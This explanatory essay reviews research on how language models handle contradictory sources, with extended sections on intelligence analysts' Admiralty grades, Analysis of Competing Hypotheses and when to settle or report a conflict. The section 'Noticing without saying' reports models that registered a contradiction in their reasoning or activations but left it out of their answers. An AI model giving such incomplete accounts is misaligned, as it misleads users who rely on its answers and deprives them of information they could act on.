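That comparison doesn't show that the models detected the conflict while calculating. Asking a model to look for contradictions gives it a different task, and it may find one only because of the request. Likewise, a person who proofreads a contract after signing it may spot an error they missed when they signed. Finding a contradiction on request shows that a model can do so, but other evidence is needed to tell whether it never checked during the original task or found the conflict and didn't report it.

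Asking a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably help it detect contradictions either. Gokul and colleagues found that it improved Claude 3 Sonnet's performance by 31% but reduced Llama 3.3 70B's by 26%.

### Learned knowledge as a tie-breaker

A model that already associates a question with one of two conflicting answers may treat the other as noise. Cheng and colleagues found that models were much more likely to use learned knowledge to resolve a conflict when they had a prior belief about the answer. This shows that learned knowledge affects which answer models choose, but not that it stops them from detecting the conflict.

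Learned knowledge also can't be the main reason models pass over contradictions, because they didn't readily report contradictions about facts none of them had learned, such as the capital of Xaltruvia or the number of range hoods in a company's ledger.

Training can leave a model with preferences that have nothing to do with knowledge, and these may break ties too. In the Xaltruvia experiment, Llama-3.1-8B strongly favored some invented names over others. In Kurfalı and Östling's baseline arrangement, its odds of choosing "Zequarith" were about a twelfth of its odds of choosing "Dralveth". Stating a name five times instead of once also multiplied the odds of the model choosing it, by about 2 for Llama-3.3-70B and 63 for Llama-3.1-8B.

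But a strong preference doesn't show that the model failed to register the alternative. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) offers some evidence that models do register claims that contradict what they have learned. The paper examined a model's **activations**, the numbers it computes while processing text. Statements that agreed with what the model had learned and statements that conflicted with it produced two distinguishable groups of activations. This result counts somewhat against the conjecture that learned knowledge removes a conflict before the model registers it.

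### Noticing without saying

The clearest examples of this are in the models' written reasoning. GPT-5.5 noted the two "Total Score" columns while working, and GLM-5.2 noted the duplicate carbon dioxide readings, but neither mentioned the problem in its answer. Anyone with the full records of the models' work could count how often this happens.

A model may also register a conflict without mentioning it. Researchers test for this by training a **probe**, a simple classifier that predicts from a model's activations whether its input was contradictory. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports results from such probes for Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. For most types of conflict, a probe given a contradictory input and a consistent one could pick out the contradictory input more than 85% of the time.

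The signal for conflicts about dates appeared especially early in Llama-3.1-8B's processing, yet the model answered only 19.5% of the date questions correctly. When the researchers shifted the model's activations toward the average of those produced by each piece of evidence alone, accuracy rose to 38.7%. This suggests that the model had taken in useful evidence but wasn't using it. However, the experiment measured correct answers, not whether the model reported the conflict.

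Probes can mislead when researchers create a contradiction by editing a text, because the probe may partly detect signs of the editing instead of the contradiction. Even a genuine signal of the contradiction may have no effect on the model's answer. Kawada and Kellis found activations in a Llama model that showed whether it judged a proposed answer to be valid, but changing those activations barely affected its decisions. The same kind of change did affect a Gemma model's decisions.

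In *Hidden Commitment*, Assefa and Cho (2026) went further by changing the activations linked to disclosure. They gave Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small model, pairs of documents with incompatible answers and told it to mention any conflict. It did so in only 35.3% of 1,500 responses. For example, when one document dated the first Pokémon game to 1996 and the other to 1989, the model answered 1989 without mentioning the conflict.

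Assefa and Cho found two separate patterns in the model's activations. One was strongest as the model produced its answer and showed which document it was following. Strengthening this pattern raised the share of answers taken from the second document from 51.5% to 74.7%, while reversing it lowered the share to 32.2%. The other pattern appeared in a later layer, before the response began, and gave a weaker indication of whether the model would mention the conflict.

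They then took 109 cases in which the model had ignored the instruction and couldn't have answered from memory. Strengthening the disclosure pattern made it acknowledge the conflict in up to 29 of them. Adding a second adjustment, meant to stop the model from settling on one side, raised this to 46. In the Pokémon case, a moderate adjustment made the model give both dates and explain that the documents couldn't settle the question.

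So the model had the information it needed to describe the conflict, and its choice of source was at least partly separate from whether it mentioned the disagreement. This doesn't prove that it had noticed the conflict before the adjustment, which may have prompted it to go back and compare the documents, as a direct question would. Assefa and Cho also tested the disclosure adjustment only on contradictory documents, so it might make the model report conflicts in documents that agree. More than half of the 109 answers stayed one-sided.

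Another experiment shows that a model can lose information about the right answer in the final step of choosing what to say. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), a model had to decide whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered "yes" every time and was right half the time. But its internal preference for "yes" over "no" was usually stronger when the conclusion followed. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy to 81%.

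Something similar could explain why models in the *ECON* tests missed many conflicts but were usually right about the ones they reported. They may need too strong a signal before they report a conflict, perhaps because training rewards confident answers. This is a guess, because the same pattern would appear if the models couldn't recognize the harder conflicts.

A user probably can't fix such a cut-off by asking the model for a confidence score. On two test sets, the model in *Conflict-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Generation* assigned a confidence between 0.85 and 0.99 to every conflict it reported, so the system's acceptance threshold of 0.40 never changed a verdict.

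### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Kurfalı proposes looking inside models to find out whether they never represent a conflict, represent it early and then lose it, or represent it throughout while something like repetition overrides it. Probes at each layer could distinguish the first two possibilities. Researchers could then copy activations from one run of a model into another to see whether a conflict signal affects the answer.

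The other explanations are easier to test from outside. Suppose a spreadsheet gives two revenue figures for an invented company, and the software normally runs the calculation anyway. If path-following is the main problem, stopping the calculation with a "duplicate record" error should greatly increase the share of answers that report the conflict. Models should also overlook a missing figure that doesn't stop the calculation about as often as they overlook the original contradiction. The error message must not show both figures, because then the model would no longer have to find and compare them itself.

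Putting the two figures on neighboring lines, instead of thousands of rows apart, would test whether the model misses the contradiction because it has trouble comparing them. Replacing the invented company with a famous one would test the effect of learned knowledge, if researchers first check which figure the model has learned. Each change should use the same question and instructions, because a model asked for "only the full name" can leave out a conflict it would otherwise have mentioned.

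The researchers should record the model's written reasoning and activations throughout. If a conflict signal is present when the model doesn't mention a contradiction, and strengthening that signal makes it report real contradictions without inventing new ones, then a large part of the problem is that the model notices contradictions but doesn't report them. If the signal appears only after someone asks about a conflict, the model probably never compared the evidence on its own.

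Asking the model afterwards whether it had noticed the contradiction would give much weaker evidence. The model could reread the documents before replying, and Kawada and Kellis found that a model's stated verdict can later change to match an answer the researchers altered.

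## How do intelligence analysts weigh reports that disagree, and do their methods work?

Intelligence analysts often receive contradictory reports, and their agencies give them written procedures for comparing the reports before drawing a conclusion. Language models tend to skip that comparison, so these procedures may be worth borrowing. They can show a reader where the evidence disagrees. But in controlled trials the best-known procedure has improved judgment little or not at all, and an older one defines its grades so loosely that trained officers interpret the same grade very differently.

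### The Admiralty Code

During the Second World War, British naval intelligence developed what is usually called the **Admiralty Code**, a two-part grade for incoming reports. An officer gives the source a letter and the information a number. NATO doctrine still includes this system.

| Source | Meaning | Information | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
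| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The letter reflects the source's record, and the number reflects how well the content fits everything else known about the subject. Officers are supposed to judge the two separately, because a source's record doesn't settle whether a particular report is true. Otherwise, they could rate a trusted agent's mistake as accurate or dismiss a correct report from an unreliable source.

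A report graded A5 comes from a completely reliable source but is probably untrue. Suppose an agent who has been right for years says that a tank division has left its base, while satellite photographs appear to show it still there. Someone may have fooled the agent, or the tanks in the photographs may be decoys. A reader who sees the A5 knows that a good source and the rest of the evidence disagree. A single grade of "medium" would not show this.

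Conflicting evidence and missing evidence also get different numbers. Under an older NATO standard, a 5 means the report contradicts earlier information or departs sharply from the subject's usual behavior, and a 6 means there is nothing to compare the report with. This is close to Belnap's distinction between "both" and "neither".

But the standard has two weaknesses. First, when two reports conflict, the later one gets the 5. If the clerk says that a shipment arrived and the driver later denies it, the driver's report gets the 5, and the clerk's keeps its grade unless somebody changes it. Second, a report can get a 1 because a second source repeats it, even if that source got the story from the first.

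### What the grades mean to the people who use them

In *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, Samet (1975) asked 37 US Army captains near the end of an intelligence course how likely a report with each pair of grades was to be true. Their average answers were 96% for A1, 75% for E1, 38% for A5 and 14% for E5.

The 38% for A5 is hard to call right or wrong, because the code doesn't specify how to combine the two grades, and a reader could defend very different figures. The captains gave a report 86% if they knew only that its source was an A, and 21% if they knew only that its information was a 5. If the 5 leaves out the source's reliability, combining the two figures with Bayes' rule gives about 62% (assuming the 86% started from even odds). If the 5 already includes the source's reliability, the answer is 21%.

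The captains also disagreed about single grades. "Possibly true" meant 40% to one captain and 80% to another.

Most of them didn't treat the letter and number as separate judgments either. When Samet gave them one grade and asked them to guess the other, 27 of the 37 expected a match, such as a 2 with a B. In a questionnaire, 24 said they couldn't truly judge the two independently. Samet describes an earlier Army field exercise in which 87% of the graded reports had matching pairs, such as A1 or C3, and 74% were B2.

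Some matching between source and report grades is reasonable, since reliable sources tend to send accurate reports. Routine reports from friendly units might well deserve a B2. But a grade like A5, which marks an improbable report from a reliable source, is useful because its two parts differ, and officers who let one grade suggest the other will rarely assign it.

Two more recent experiments tested how people interpret mismatched grades. In the first, 74 Canadian and British intelligence analysts saw only each report's grades and judged how likely the report was to be accurate, how trustworthy and informative it was, and how likely they would be to use it. In the second, 175 members of the public did the same. Both groups answered most of the questions twice so the researchers could check how consistent their answers were.

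The analysts thought an E1 report slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5, but rated the A5 more trustworthy. So which report is favored can depend on whether people are asked about accuracy or trustworthiness. The public also trusted the A5 more, but saw no clear difference in accuracy.

In the new experiments, answers were most stable for partly mismatched grades such as A3 and C1, and the analysts' answers were least stable for fully matched grades such as A1 and E5. These results didn't confirm earlier work, which had suggested that people's answers are less stable when the grades don't match.

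Differences in scoring probably explain much of the disagreement. The older method gave lower error scores to extreme answers, which people tend to give for A1 and E5, while the newer one mildly penalized them. The fairest comparison is between C3 and the two strongest mismatches, A5 and E1, because all three get middling answers. In a reanalysis of the older data, the average error was 0.16 for C3, 0.21 for A5 and 0.24 for E1, and only the difference between C3 and E1 was statistically significant. Mismatched grades may make people a little less consistent, but the evidence is weak.

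Daniel Irwin and David Mandel, who study intelligence methods, argued in 2019 that scales like this hide the evaluator's subjective judgment instead of guiding it. They recommended stating a numerical probability that the information is accurate and revising it as new information arrives. Revision would keep the second report from getting all the blame. Samet had also suggested a single number for the report's likelihood of being true, but an A5 and a C3 can have similar probabilities, so the number alone would not distinguish them. It seems better to keep the source's record and add the number.

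### Analysis of Competing Hypotheses

A grade describes one report. To reach a conclusion from many, agencies in the United States, Britain and elsewhere teach **Analysis of Competing Hypotheses** (ACH), which Richards Heuer, a veteran of the CIA, described in a 1999 book. Heuer worried about confirmation bias, the tendency to settle on one explanation and then collect facts that fit it. The method has eight steps:

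1. List all the plausible hypotheses.
2. List the significant evidence.
3. Put the hypotheses and evidence in a table, and mark whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis.
4. Remove evidence that doesn't help to tell the hypotheses apart.
5. Add up the evidence against each hypothesis, and provisionally rank highest the one with the least against it.
6. Check whether the ranking depends on a few critical items that might be wrong.
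7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, including the less likely ones.
8. Say what future events would change the conclusion.

Suppose a shopkeeper can't find a shipment. It may be lost in the warehouse, it may have gone to the wrong address, or it may never have left the supplier. The shopkeeper has five reports. In the table, 0 means a report is consistent with a hypothesis, −1 means it's inconsistent, and −2 means it's very inconsistent.

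| Report | Lost in the warehouse | Wrong address | Never left the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier issued an invoice when the shopkeeper ordered | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The supplier's log shows that the van left with the shipment | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| The warehouse clerk says it arrived | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The clerk's assistant says it arrived | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| The driver's delivery photo shows another building | −2 | 0 | −2 |
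| Total | −2 | −2 | −6 |

A report that fits a hypothesis supports it only if the report would be less likely under the others. The invoice fits all three hypotheses, so it doesn't help in choosing between them, and the log fits two. The warehouse hypothesis fits four of the five reports, the most of the three, but the photo would be surprising if the shipment had reached the warehouse, however many other reports fit. This is why Heuer told analysts to concentrate on evidence against each hypothesis.

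The first two hypotheses are tied at −2. If the assistant is only repeating the clerk, the two reports should count as one, and "wrong address" has the best score at −1. In the sixth step, the shopkeeper checks how fragile this result is. If the driver attached the wrong photo, nothing counts against the warehouse, and it becomes the best explanation again. The shopkeeper now knows that the clerk and the photo conflict and that the answer depends on the photo, so the next thing to check is when and where the driver took it.

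But the method's scoring rule has a serious flaw, because it can favor the hypothesis with less support. Suppose four reports contradict neither hypothesis but are each twice as likely under A as under B, and a fifth is five times as likely under B as under A. By Bayes' rule, the five reports together favor A by 16 to 5. But if the analyst scores the fifth report −2 for A and −1 for B, B comes out ahead, because the first four reports don't affect the totals.

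Heuer's emphasis on evidence against a hypothesis follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who pointed out that a single black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, which no number of white swans can prove. Critics reply that intelligence questions are usually about particular events rather than universal laws, and that a single contrary report seldom settles them because it may be false.

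### Trials of the method

Agencies have taught ACH widely, but there have been few good tests of it. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to use ACH or to work as they liked. Those in the ACH group had just completed their training in the method.

They had to work out which of four tribes a man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe, such as using social media or speaking a certain language. The researchers could calculate the correct probabilities from these figures: 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, if the characteristics were independent.

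| | ACH | No set method |
|---|---|---|
| Average error for each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Match between the analyst's ranking and the correct one (1 is perfect) | 0.29 | 0.24 |

The ACH group did slightly better on ranking and worse on the other two measures, but all three differences were small enough to be due to chance. Both groups did poorly. Random answers would have had an average error of 33 points.

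Analysts who used ACH were much better at recognizing which characteristics helped tell the tribes apart, but this didn't make their conclusions more accurate. Dhami and colleagues also found that the trained analysts skipped some steps, so the trial tested ACH as analysts use it, which may differ from the textbook method.

A simple correction worked better than the training. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities to total 100% cut the average error across both groups from 23 points to 15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts cut it to 9, and averaging just three analysts' answers achieved most of that gain.

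All the information in that trial was accurate, so it didn't test how people handle contradictory sources. Karvetski and Mandel (2020) came much closer in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*. They gave 227 Canadian university graduates six graffiti cases and asked whether the suspect in each was a gang member or a street artist. Each case had a background check and reports from two informants with Admiralty grades.

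In one case, the background check made it "likely" that the suspect was a street artist. An F3 informant agreed, but an A1 informant said that the suspect was a gang member. Before seeing the cases, participants had said what probabilities they attached to these terms. If someone took "likely" to mean 75%, F3 to mean 55% and A1 to mean 95%, the odds that the suspect was a gang member should be:

1/3 × 45/55 × 95/5 ≈ 5.2, or a probability of 84%

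So two of the three reports point to a street artist, but the strongest one should outweigh them.

ACH didn't bring people's answers any closer to the probabilities calculated from their own figures. Both groups were far too cautious. On average, the calculated probabilities were 33 points away from 50%, but the participants' answers were only 13 points away, even after the researchers corrected for totals over 100%. Each case also came in two versions, with the claims swapped. A person's answers to the two versions differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

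Participants using ACH gave weight to reports they considered worthless. If a participant thought an informant was no better than a coin toss, that informant's claim should have had no influence. In the ACH tables, it still had about 30% of the effect of a claim from a perfectly reliable informant, so three worthless informants could almost cancel out a perfect one. ACH didn't prevent this mistake, but it may not have caused it, because Karvetski and Mandel didn't collect these ratings from the other group.

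The participants weren't analysts. The cases had no known right answers, so this experiment measured whether people were consistent with their own beliefs. But its results fit other trials that Karvetski and Mandel describe. In one, people using ACH treated two perfectly correlated pieces of evidence as independent, and this error got worse when the overlap was made more obvious. In another, by Martha Whitesmith, ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which people read the evidence. Whitesmith's result is useful because Mandel and a few collaborators ran most of the other recent trials.

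It's also unclear how many analysts have the problem that ACH is meant to fix. In one experiment, 62 Dutch analysts and officer cadets read tables that already showed which evidence fit which hypothesis. About 66% weighed both sides, 19% relied only on evidence for a hypothesis, and 15% relied only on evidence against. Nearly everyone who weighed both sides changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. Only a third of those who relied on evidence against did, but that group had just nine people.

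### Replies from the method's defenders

The most common defense of these methods is that the trials are simpler than real analysis. Real analysts have to think of the hypotheses themselves, their sources may be lying, and nobody gives them exact percentages. The defense is fair, because an experiment that lists every possibility can't measure how much a method helps people remember the ones they would otherwise neglect. The researchers reply that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a hard one, but that doesn't follow if the main benefit comes from the first step, thinking of hypotheses, which the trials left out.

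The trial with 50 analysts also found no clear benefit from ACH in how they ranked hypotheses. This weakens another defense of ACH, that it is meant to rank hypotheses and not to produce exact probabilities.

Defenders also value the record the method leaves. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform* describes such methods as a way to make analysts "show their work". Heuer thought the table could help a team find exactly where its members disagree. The trials measured individual judgments, so they don't test whether a supervisor who reads the table is more likely to catch an error. In the missing shipment example, someone reading the table could see at once that the answer depends entirely on the photo, even if the shopkeeper had drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

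The trials give some reason to think ACH can do harm, although some intelligence professionals say they have nothing to lose by using it, since analysts can't simply rely on intuition. People who used ACH were sometimes less consistent, and it takes time they could spend thinking about the evidence. Agencies could also average several analysts' estimates, which has better support. The table seems worth keeping as a record of the evidence, but there's no good reason to trust its totals.

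### The US analytic standards

Congress passed a law in 2004 to reform the US intelligence agencies, after the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the failure to find the weapons that the agencies had said Iraq possessed. The law led to Intelligence Community Directive 203, which sets standards for analysis across all the agencies. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) lists the directive's nine "tradecraft" standards, several of which apply to conflicting evidence. Analysts must describe the quality and credibility of their sources, explain what makes them uncertain, separate reported facts from their own assumptions and judgments, and consider alternative explanations. The standard on clear argument also requires them to acknowledge important information that goes against their conclusions.

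An analyst might write "an even chance, with low confidence" either for lack of reports or because the reports are evenly split. If the analyst explains the uncertainty, the reader knows whether to look for a first source or investigate the sources that disagree.

A central office grades a random sample of reports each year. Two graders score each report from 0 to 3 on eight of the nine standards, leaving out accuracy because it is so hard to judge. They discuss their scores until they agree, and a third person reviews the result.

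Riehle illustrates the difficulty with a 1951 review in which Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee checked 36 of its own assessments of Communist intentions. The committee found that 25 had proved correct, three were wrong and eight were "not yet proved incorrect". The reviewers admitted that some assessments were vague enough to allow a wide margin of error. The committee had also failed to foresee the Berlin blockade and North Korea's invasion of the South, and a score based only on its written assessments would not count those failures.

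Because the grading leaves out accuracy, a report can score well and still be wrong. In 2010, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency said the agency's reports had steadily improved against the standards, but that doesn't show their conclusions were right more often. Critics also warn that tired graders may just tick boxes, and that scores vary widely between graders who haven't practiced on the same examples. The standards are more useful as a list of what a reader needs to know than as a measure of good judgment.

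### Recorded dissent on Iraq

The US National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002 on Iraq's weapons, which predates the directive, shows what recording a disagreement can achieve. Iraq had been trying to buy thousands of high-strength aluminum tubes. The CIA and most other agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium for nuclear weapons. Experts at the Department of Energy, which knew more about centrifuges than any other part of the government, thought the tubes were poorly suited to this and were probably for something else. The State Department's intelligence bureau agreed with them.

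The estimate gave the majority's conclusion, named the agencies that disagreed and set out their reasons. An attentive reader could also see which conclusions depended on the tubes. The State Department's bureau considered them central to the argument that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, and found no compelling case that it was. The Department of Energy rejected the same evidence but still believed, on other grounds, that Iraq was rebuilding the program.

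After the invasion, US inspectors concluded that the tubes were most likely for conventional rockets and that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear program. The majority was therefore wrong, and counting the agencies on each side would have been a poor way to settle the question. The two dissents about the tubes also shouldn't be counted as independent, since the State Department's bureau said it was relying on the Energy Department's experts.

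Recording the dissent didn't stop the majority's view from shaping the case for war. One reason is that the public version of the estimate, released the same month, gave less detail about the disagreement. It said only that "some" specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons. It didn't name the dissenting agencies or explain that they included the government's centrifuge experts, so readers couldn't tell how seriously to take the dissent.

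A procedure for handling disagreement also offers little protection against a false report that nobody contradicts. The estimate stated that Iraq had mobile laboratories for making biological weapons, and no agency recorded an objection. That claim came largely from an informant code-named Curveball, who said he had worked on the program as a chemical engineer. He had made the story up. His story was misleading evidence, like the lone wrong figure in a spreadsheet. To guard against such reports, analysts also have to describe how good their sources are.

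### What carries over to language models

John Borek and Seth Marcotte used the analysts' official rating scale to grade Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with those of human analysts. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models did best at considering alternatives, explaining why a finding mattered, and arguing clearly. They had trouble describing the quality of their sources, expressing uncertainty, and separating facts from assumptions and judgments.

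That combination is a problem when evidence conflicts. A clear, well-argued report is persuasive, but if it doesn't describe its sources, the reader can't tell whether the argument rests on an audited account or a rumor. The high score for alternatives is only partly reassuring, because a model can list several explanations for an event without mentioning that two of its sources contradict each other about what happened.

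These ratings may also soon be out of date, because both products often change their underlying models. A US Air Force intelligence unit still treats the broader problem as unsolved. In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the unit asks researchers how to verify that a model's summaries are objective and traceable to their sources.

Some earlier experiments on models come close to testing parts of the analysts' methods. Ge and colleagues gave models expert descriptions of publishers, similar to the letter in an Admiralty grade, and accuracy rose only slightly. Krishna and colleagues got a better result by telling GPT-5.5 to group medical papers by trial, which stopped it from counting one trial twice in both of the cases they tried. Their instruction identified a specific error and how to avoid it, whereas a reliability label comes with no guidance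 on how much weight to give it.

An ACH table might help models for a different reason. It would make comparing the evidence, which they often skip, part of the task. Models in the tax study caught far more contradictions when they only had to check the facts. But the table compares each report with the hypotheses, not with the other reports. If a model doesn't notice that a second sentence gives a different marital status, it may never list the hypothesis that sentence supports, and every row will look consistent.

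It would be safer to ask the model to list any statements that can't all be true before it builds the table. Ordinary software could then do the arithmetic, using all the evidence rather than only the evidence against each hypothesis. This would avoid the flaw in Heuer's totals, but the result would still depend on the model's estimates of how likely each report is under each hypothesis. The trials with people are a reason to compare any such prompt with a plain request to answer the question, because the analysts who used ACH also got better at judging the evidence but not at reaching the right conclusion.

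## When should a model report a contradiction, and when should it settle it?

A model should settle a contradiction when the evidence clearly favors one answer, and report it when the evidence doesn't or when a mistake would have serious consequences. Between these extremes, it can often do both by giving the better-supported answer and adding that another source disagrees.

### Why the sources disagree

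Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, sorted disagreements among search results by cause and matched each cause with a suitable response.

| Cause | Example | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| The answers are complementary | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? (It depends on the city.) | Combine the answers, without presenting them as a debate |
| Opinions or research findings differ | Is fasting good for people with diabetes? | Describe the disagreement neutrally |
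| Some information is outdated | How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage? (Sources give 35, 37 and 38.) | Give the latest figure, and mention the older ones if useful |
| Some information is false | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (One source says April 4, 2017, another May 30.) | Give the correct date and ignore the false one |

Unlike complementary answers, which only seem to conflict, the *Prison Break* dates really do. But one search result explains the mistake by stating that the season began on April 4 and ended on May 30. A model that notices this can settle the question without deciding which website is more trustworthy.

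Cattan and colleagues collected 458 questions, with about nine search results each, and had experts label the cause of any disagreement. Five models responded suitably 59% to 68% of the time, and 88% to 91% of the time when the prompt included the correct cause and how to respond to it. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash with step-by-step reasoning turned on.

| Cause | No guidance | Model identifies the cause first | Model is told the cause |
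|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary answers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated or false information | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Differing opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

On disputed questions, the model often gave only one view or strongly favored one, but it also hedged when the sources agreed or when the older ones were out of date. Asking it to first identify the cause of any conflict greatly improved its responses to disputed questions, but made them slightly worse when there was no conflict.

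The 36.2% figure may make the model look worse than it is. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the test on 406 of the questions with Gemini 2.5 Flash, this time with its reasoning turned off. Their grading model rated 87.9% of the unguided responses suitable, compared with 65.7% in the original study. On disputed questions, it rated 82.4% suitable. The graders didn't see the search results, so they couldn't reliably tell whether a response had left out an important view. Giving the model the correct cause of the conflict still improved its responses.

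But models often can't identify the cause of a conflict. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash identified it correctly 70% of the time. Khatri and colleagues also took 96 questions on which the sources agreed and planted a wrong answer in one search result. The model recognized the result as false information in 52% of these cases and reported no conflict in 28%. This gives models a reason to be cautious about ignoring a source they judge false without telling the reader, since they may have misjudged which source is false.

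### How sure the model should be

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 point to the reader, a wrong answer costs c points, and reporting the conflict without choosing a side is worth s points. If the model has a probability p of choosing the right side, settling is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. That is better than reporting when:

p > (s + c) / (1 + c)

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer scores −3, and reporting the contradiction scores 0.2, the model should settle the contradiction only if it's more than 80% likely to be right. This threshold rises as the penalty for a wrong answer increases.

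| Cost of a wrong answer | Required if a report is worth 0.2 | Required if a report is worth 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 75% |
| 3 | 80% | 87.5% |
| 9 | 92% | 95% |
| 99 | 99.2% | 99.5% |

A cost of 1 might suit a trivia question, and a cost of 99 the dose of a dangerous drug.

The value of a report also depends on what the reader can do with it. Suppose the reader has to choose a side after reading the report, has a probability r of choosing correctly, and loses k points' worth of time in doing so. The report is then worth r − (1 − r)c − k, and the rule becomes:

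p > r − k / (1 + c)

The model should settle a contradiction if it is more likely than the reader to be right, or only slightly less likely. In the example of the two revenue sheets, suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 3 and taking the reader's time carries a penalty of 0.2. If the reader is an accountant who can pick the right sheet 95% of the time, the model should settle only if it is more than about 90% sure. If the reader is a newcomer who would have to guess, the model should settle if it is more than about 45% sure.

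Models aren't always accurate enough to settle conflicts. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested GPT-5 on conflicts that had one correct answer. GPT-5 was right 68.0% of the time when the conflict was about dates, 61.5% when some evidence was false, and 43.6% when the conflict came from faulty reasoning. These are averages on hard questions, and a model could still settle the ones that are easy for it.

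A model needs to know which contradictions it can settle reliably. Suppose it is 95% confident but right only 70% of the time. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, settling loses an average of 0.2 points per question, while reporting would gain 0.2. Health tests by Han and colleagues showed that this kind of overconfidence is a real risk.

### False balance

The best argument for settling a contradiction is that most people who ask a question want an answer. A model that lists every discrepancy in a 50-page file leaves the user to resolve them, and the user may stop reading before reaching the one that matters. People also tend to dislike and distrust conflicting advice, so a needless report can make good evidence look weak.

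Reporting a contradiction can also mislead, by giving a strong source and a weak one equal treatment. Journalists call this false balance or false equivalence. PBS's *Avoiding false equivalence* gives the example of a story about restoring a storm-damaged coastline. If the story covers the effects of climate change, fairness doesn't require equal time for people who deny it.

Readers find it hard to correct for false balance, even with the full numbers in front of them. Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, showed 393 people how a panel of economists had responded to a statement, such as that a carbon tax would reduce emissions more cheaply than fuel-economy rules for cars (93% agreed and 2% disagreed). Some participants also read one comment from each side. When the economists strongly agreed, as in this example,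 these participants perceived less agreement than those who saw only the percentages, and were less likely to think there was enough agreement to guide government policy.

A model could easily make the evidence seem evenly split when it isn't. If nine independent studies support a treatment and one doesn't, "studies disagree" is true but misleading. Quoting each side once could make it more misleading.

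Stating clearly where the evidence lies seems to help. In an experiment by Imundo and Rapp, reminding people of the scientific consensus on climate change reduced the weight they gave to those who deny it (Northwestern University, 2022). *The influence of weight of evidence strategies* (2016) found that telling readers how experts were divided could remove some of the uncertainty caused by lopsided claims. Koehler's result suggests that a table of percentages isn't always enough, so a model should also put the conclusion in words.

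A model should also explain why a source is weak. In *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief*, van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues (2025) gave three groups of about 105 people short news articles in which a second person disputed a scientist's claim. All three groups trusted the scientist more when the critic worked in a different field. But only the students were clearly influenced by a critic's vested interest, such as working for a maker of weight-loss pills, and that effect was small. The articles mentioned the critic's employer without explaining why it mattered, so readers may need a model to explain the connection.

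When experts really disagree, a model shouldn't hide it to protect their reputation. *Sustaining positive perceptions of science* reports a survey experiment with 1,604 US adults, some of whom read a short message about how science works before they saw conflicting health information. Those who read the message viewed science more positively, and argued against it less, than people who saw only the conflict. A model could likewise explain that two diet studies followed different groups of people, if that is why their results differ.

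### What a hidden choice costs

The best argument for reporting a contradiction is that the reader may have information the model lacks. The analyst with two revenue sheets may remember that the finance team abandoned one of them in January. If the assistant uses that sheet without mentioning the conflict, the analyst has no reason to say that it was abandoned.

Simple rules for choosing a source can't settle every contradiction. In *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built 541 conflicts from an assistant's stored notes about fictional users, each designed so that the notes couldn't settle it. In one, a user asks what documents to gather for an insurance claim, and the notes contain both a written policy and a verbal exception to it. An assistant that always follows the written policy might ignore a valid exception, and one that always follows the latest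 statement might rely on a promise nobody had the authority to make. It would be better to keep all the evidence and ask for the exception in writing.

Models tended to describe such conflicts but did little about them. All five models in the study scored lowest on asking for the information that would settle them. A useful report should therefore end with a specific question, such as "Who approved the exception?"

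A reader also can't check a choice that is missing from the model's answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that showing people a model's sources tended to make them rely less on its wrong answers. Several participants who had no sources said they relied on intuition instead.

But people may not use the evidence they're shown. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-assisted fact-checking, people who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less. Readers who trust a model more may therefore be more likely to accept a wrong answer without checking it.

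Displaying a disagreement sometimes has no effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested advice from an AI system that combined separate assessments, including one based on images, and found that showing people that the assessments disagreed didn't change their decisions. In *First Impressions* (2026), by contrast, the odds that people felt they had enough information were about half as high when an AI summary conflicted with customer reviews as when the two agreed. Feeling underinformed is useful if the conflict is real and the reader can investigate it, but it wastes the reader's time if the model could have settled the matter.

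### Settling and disclosing

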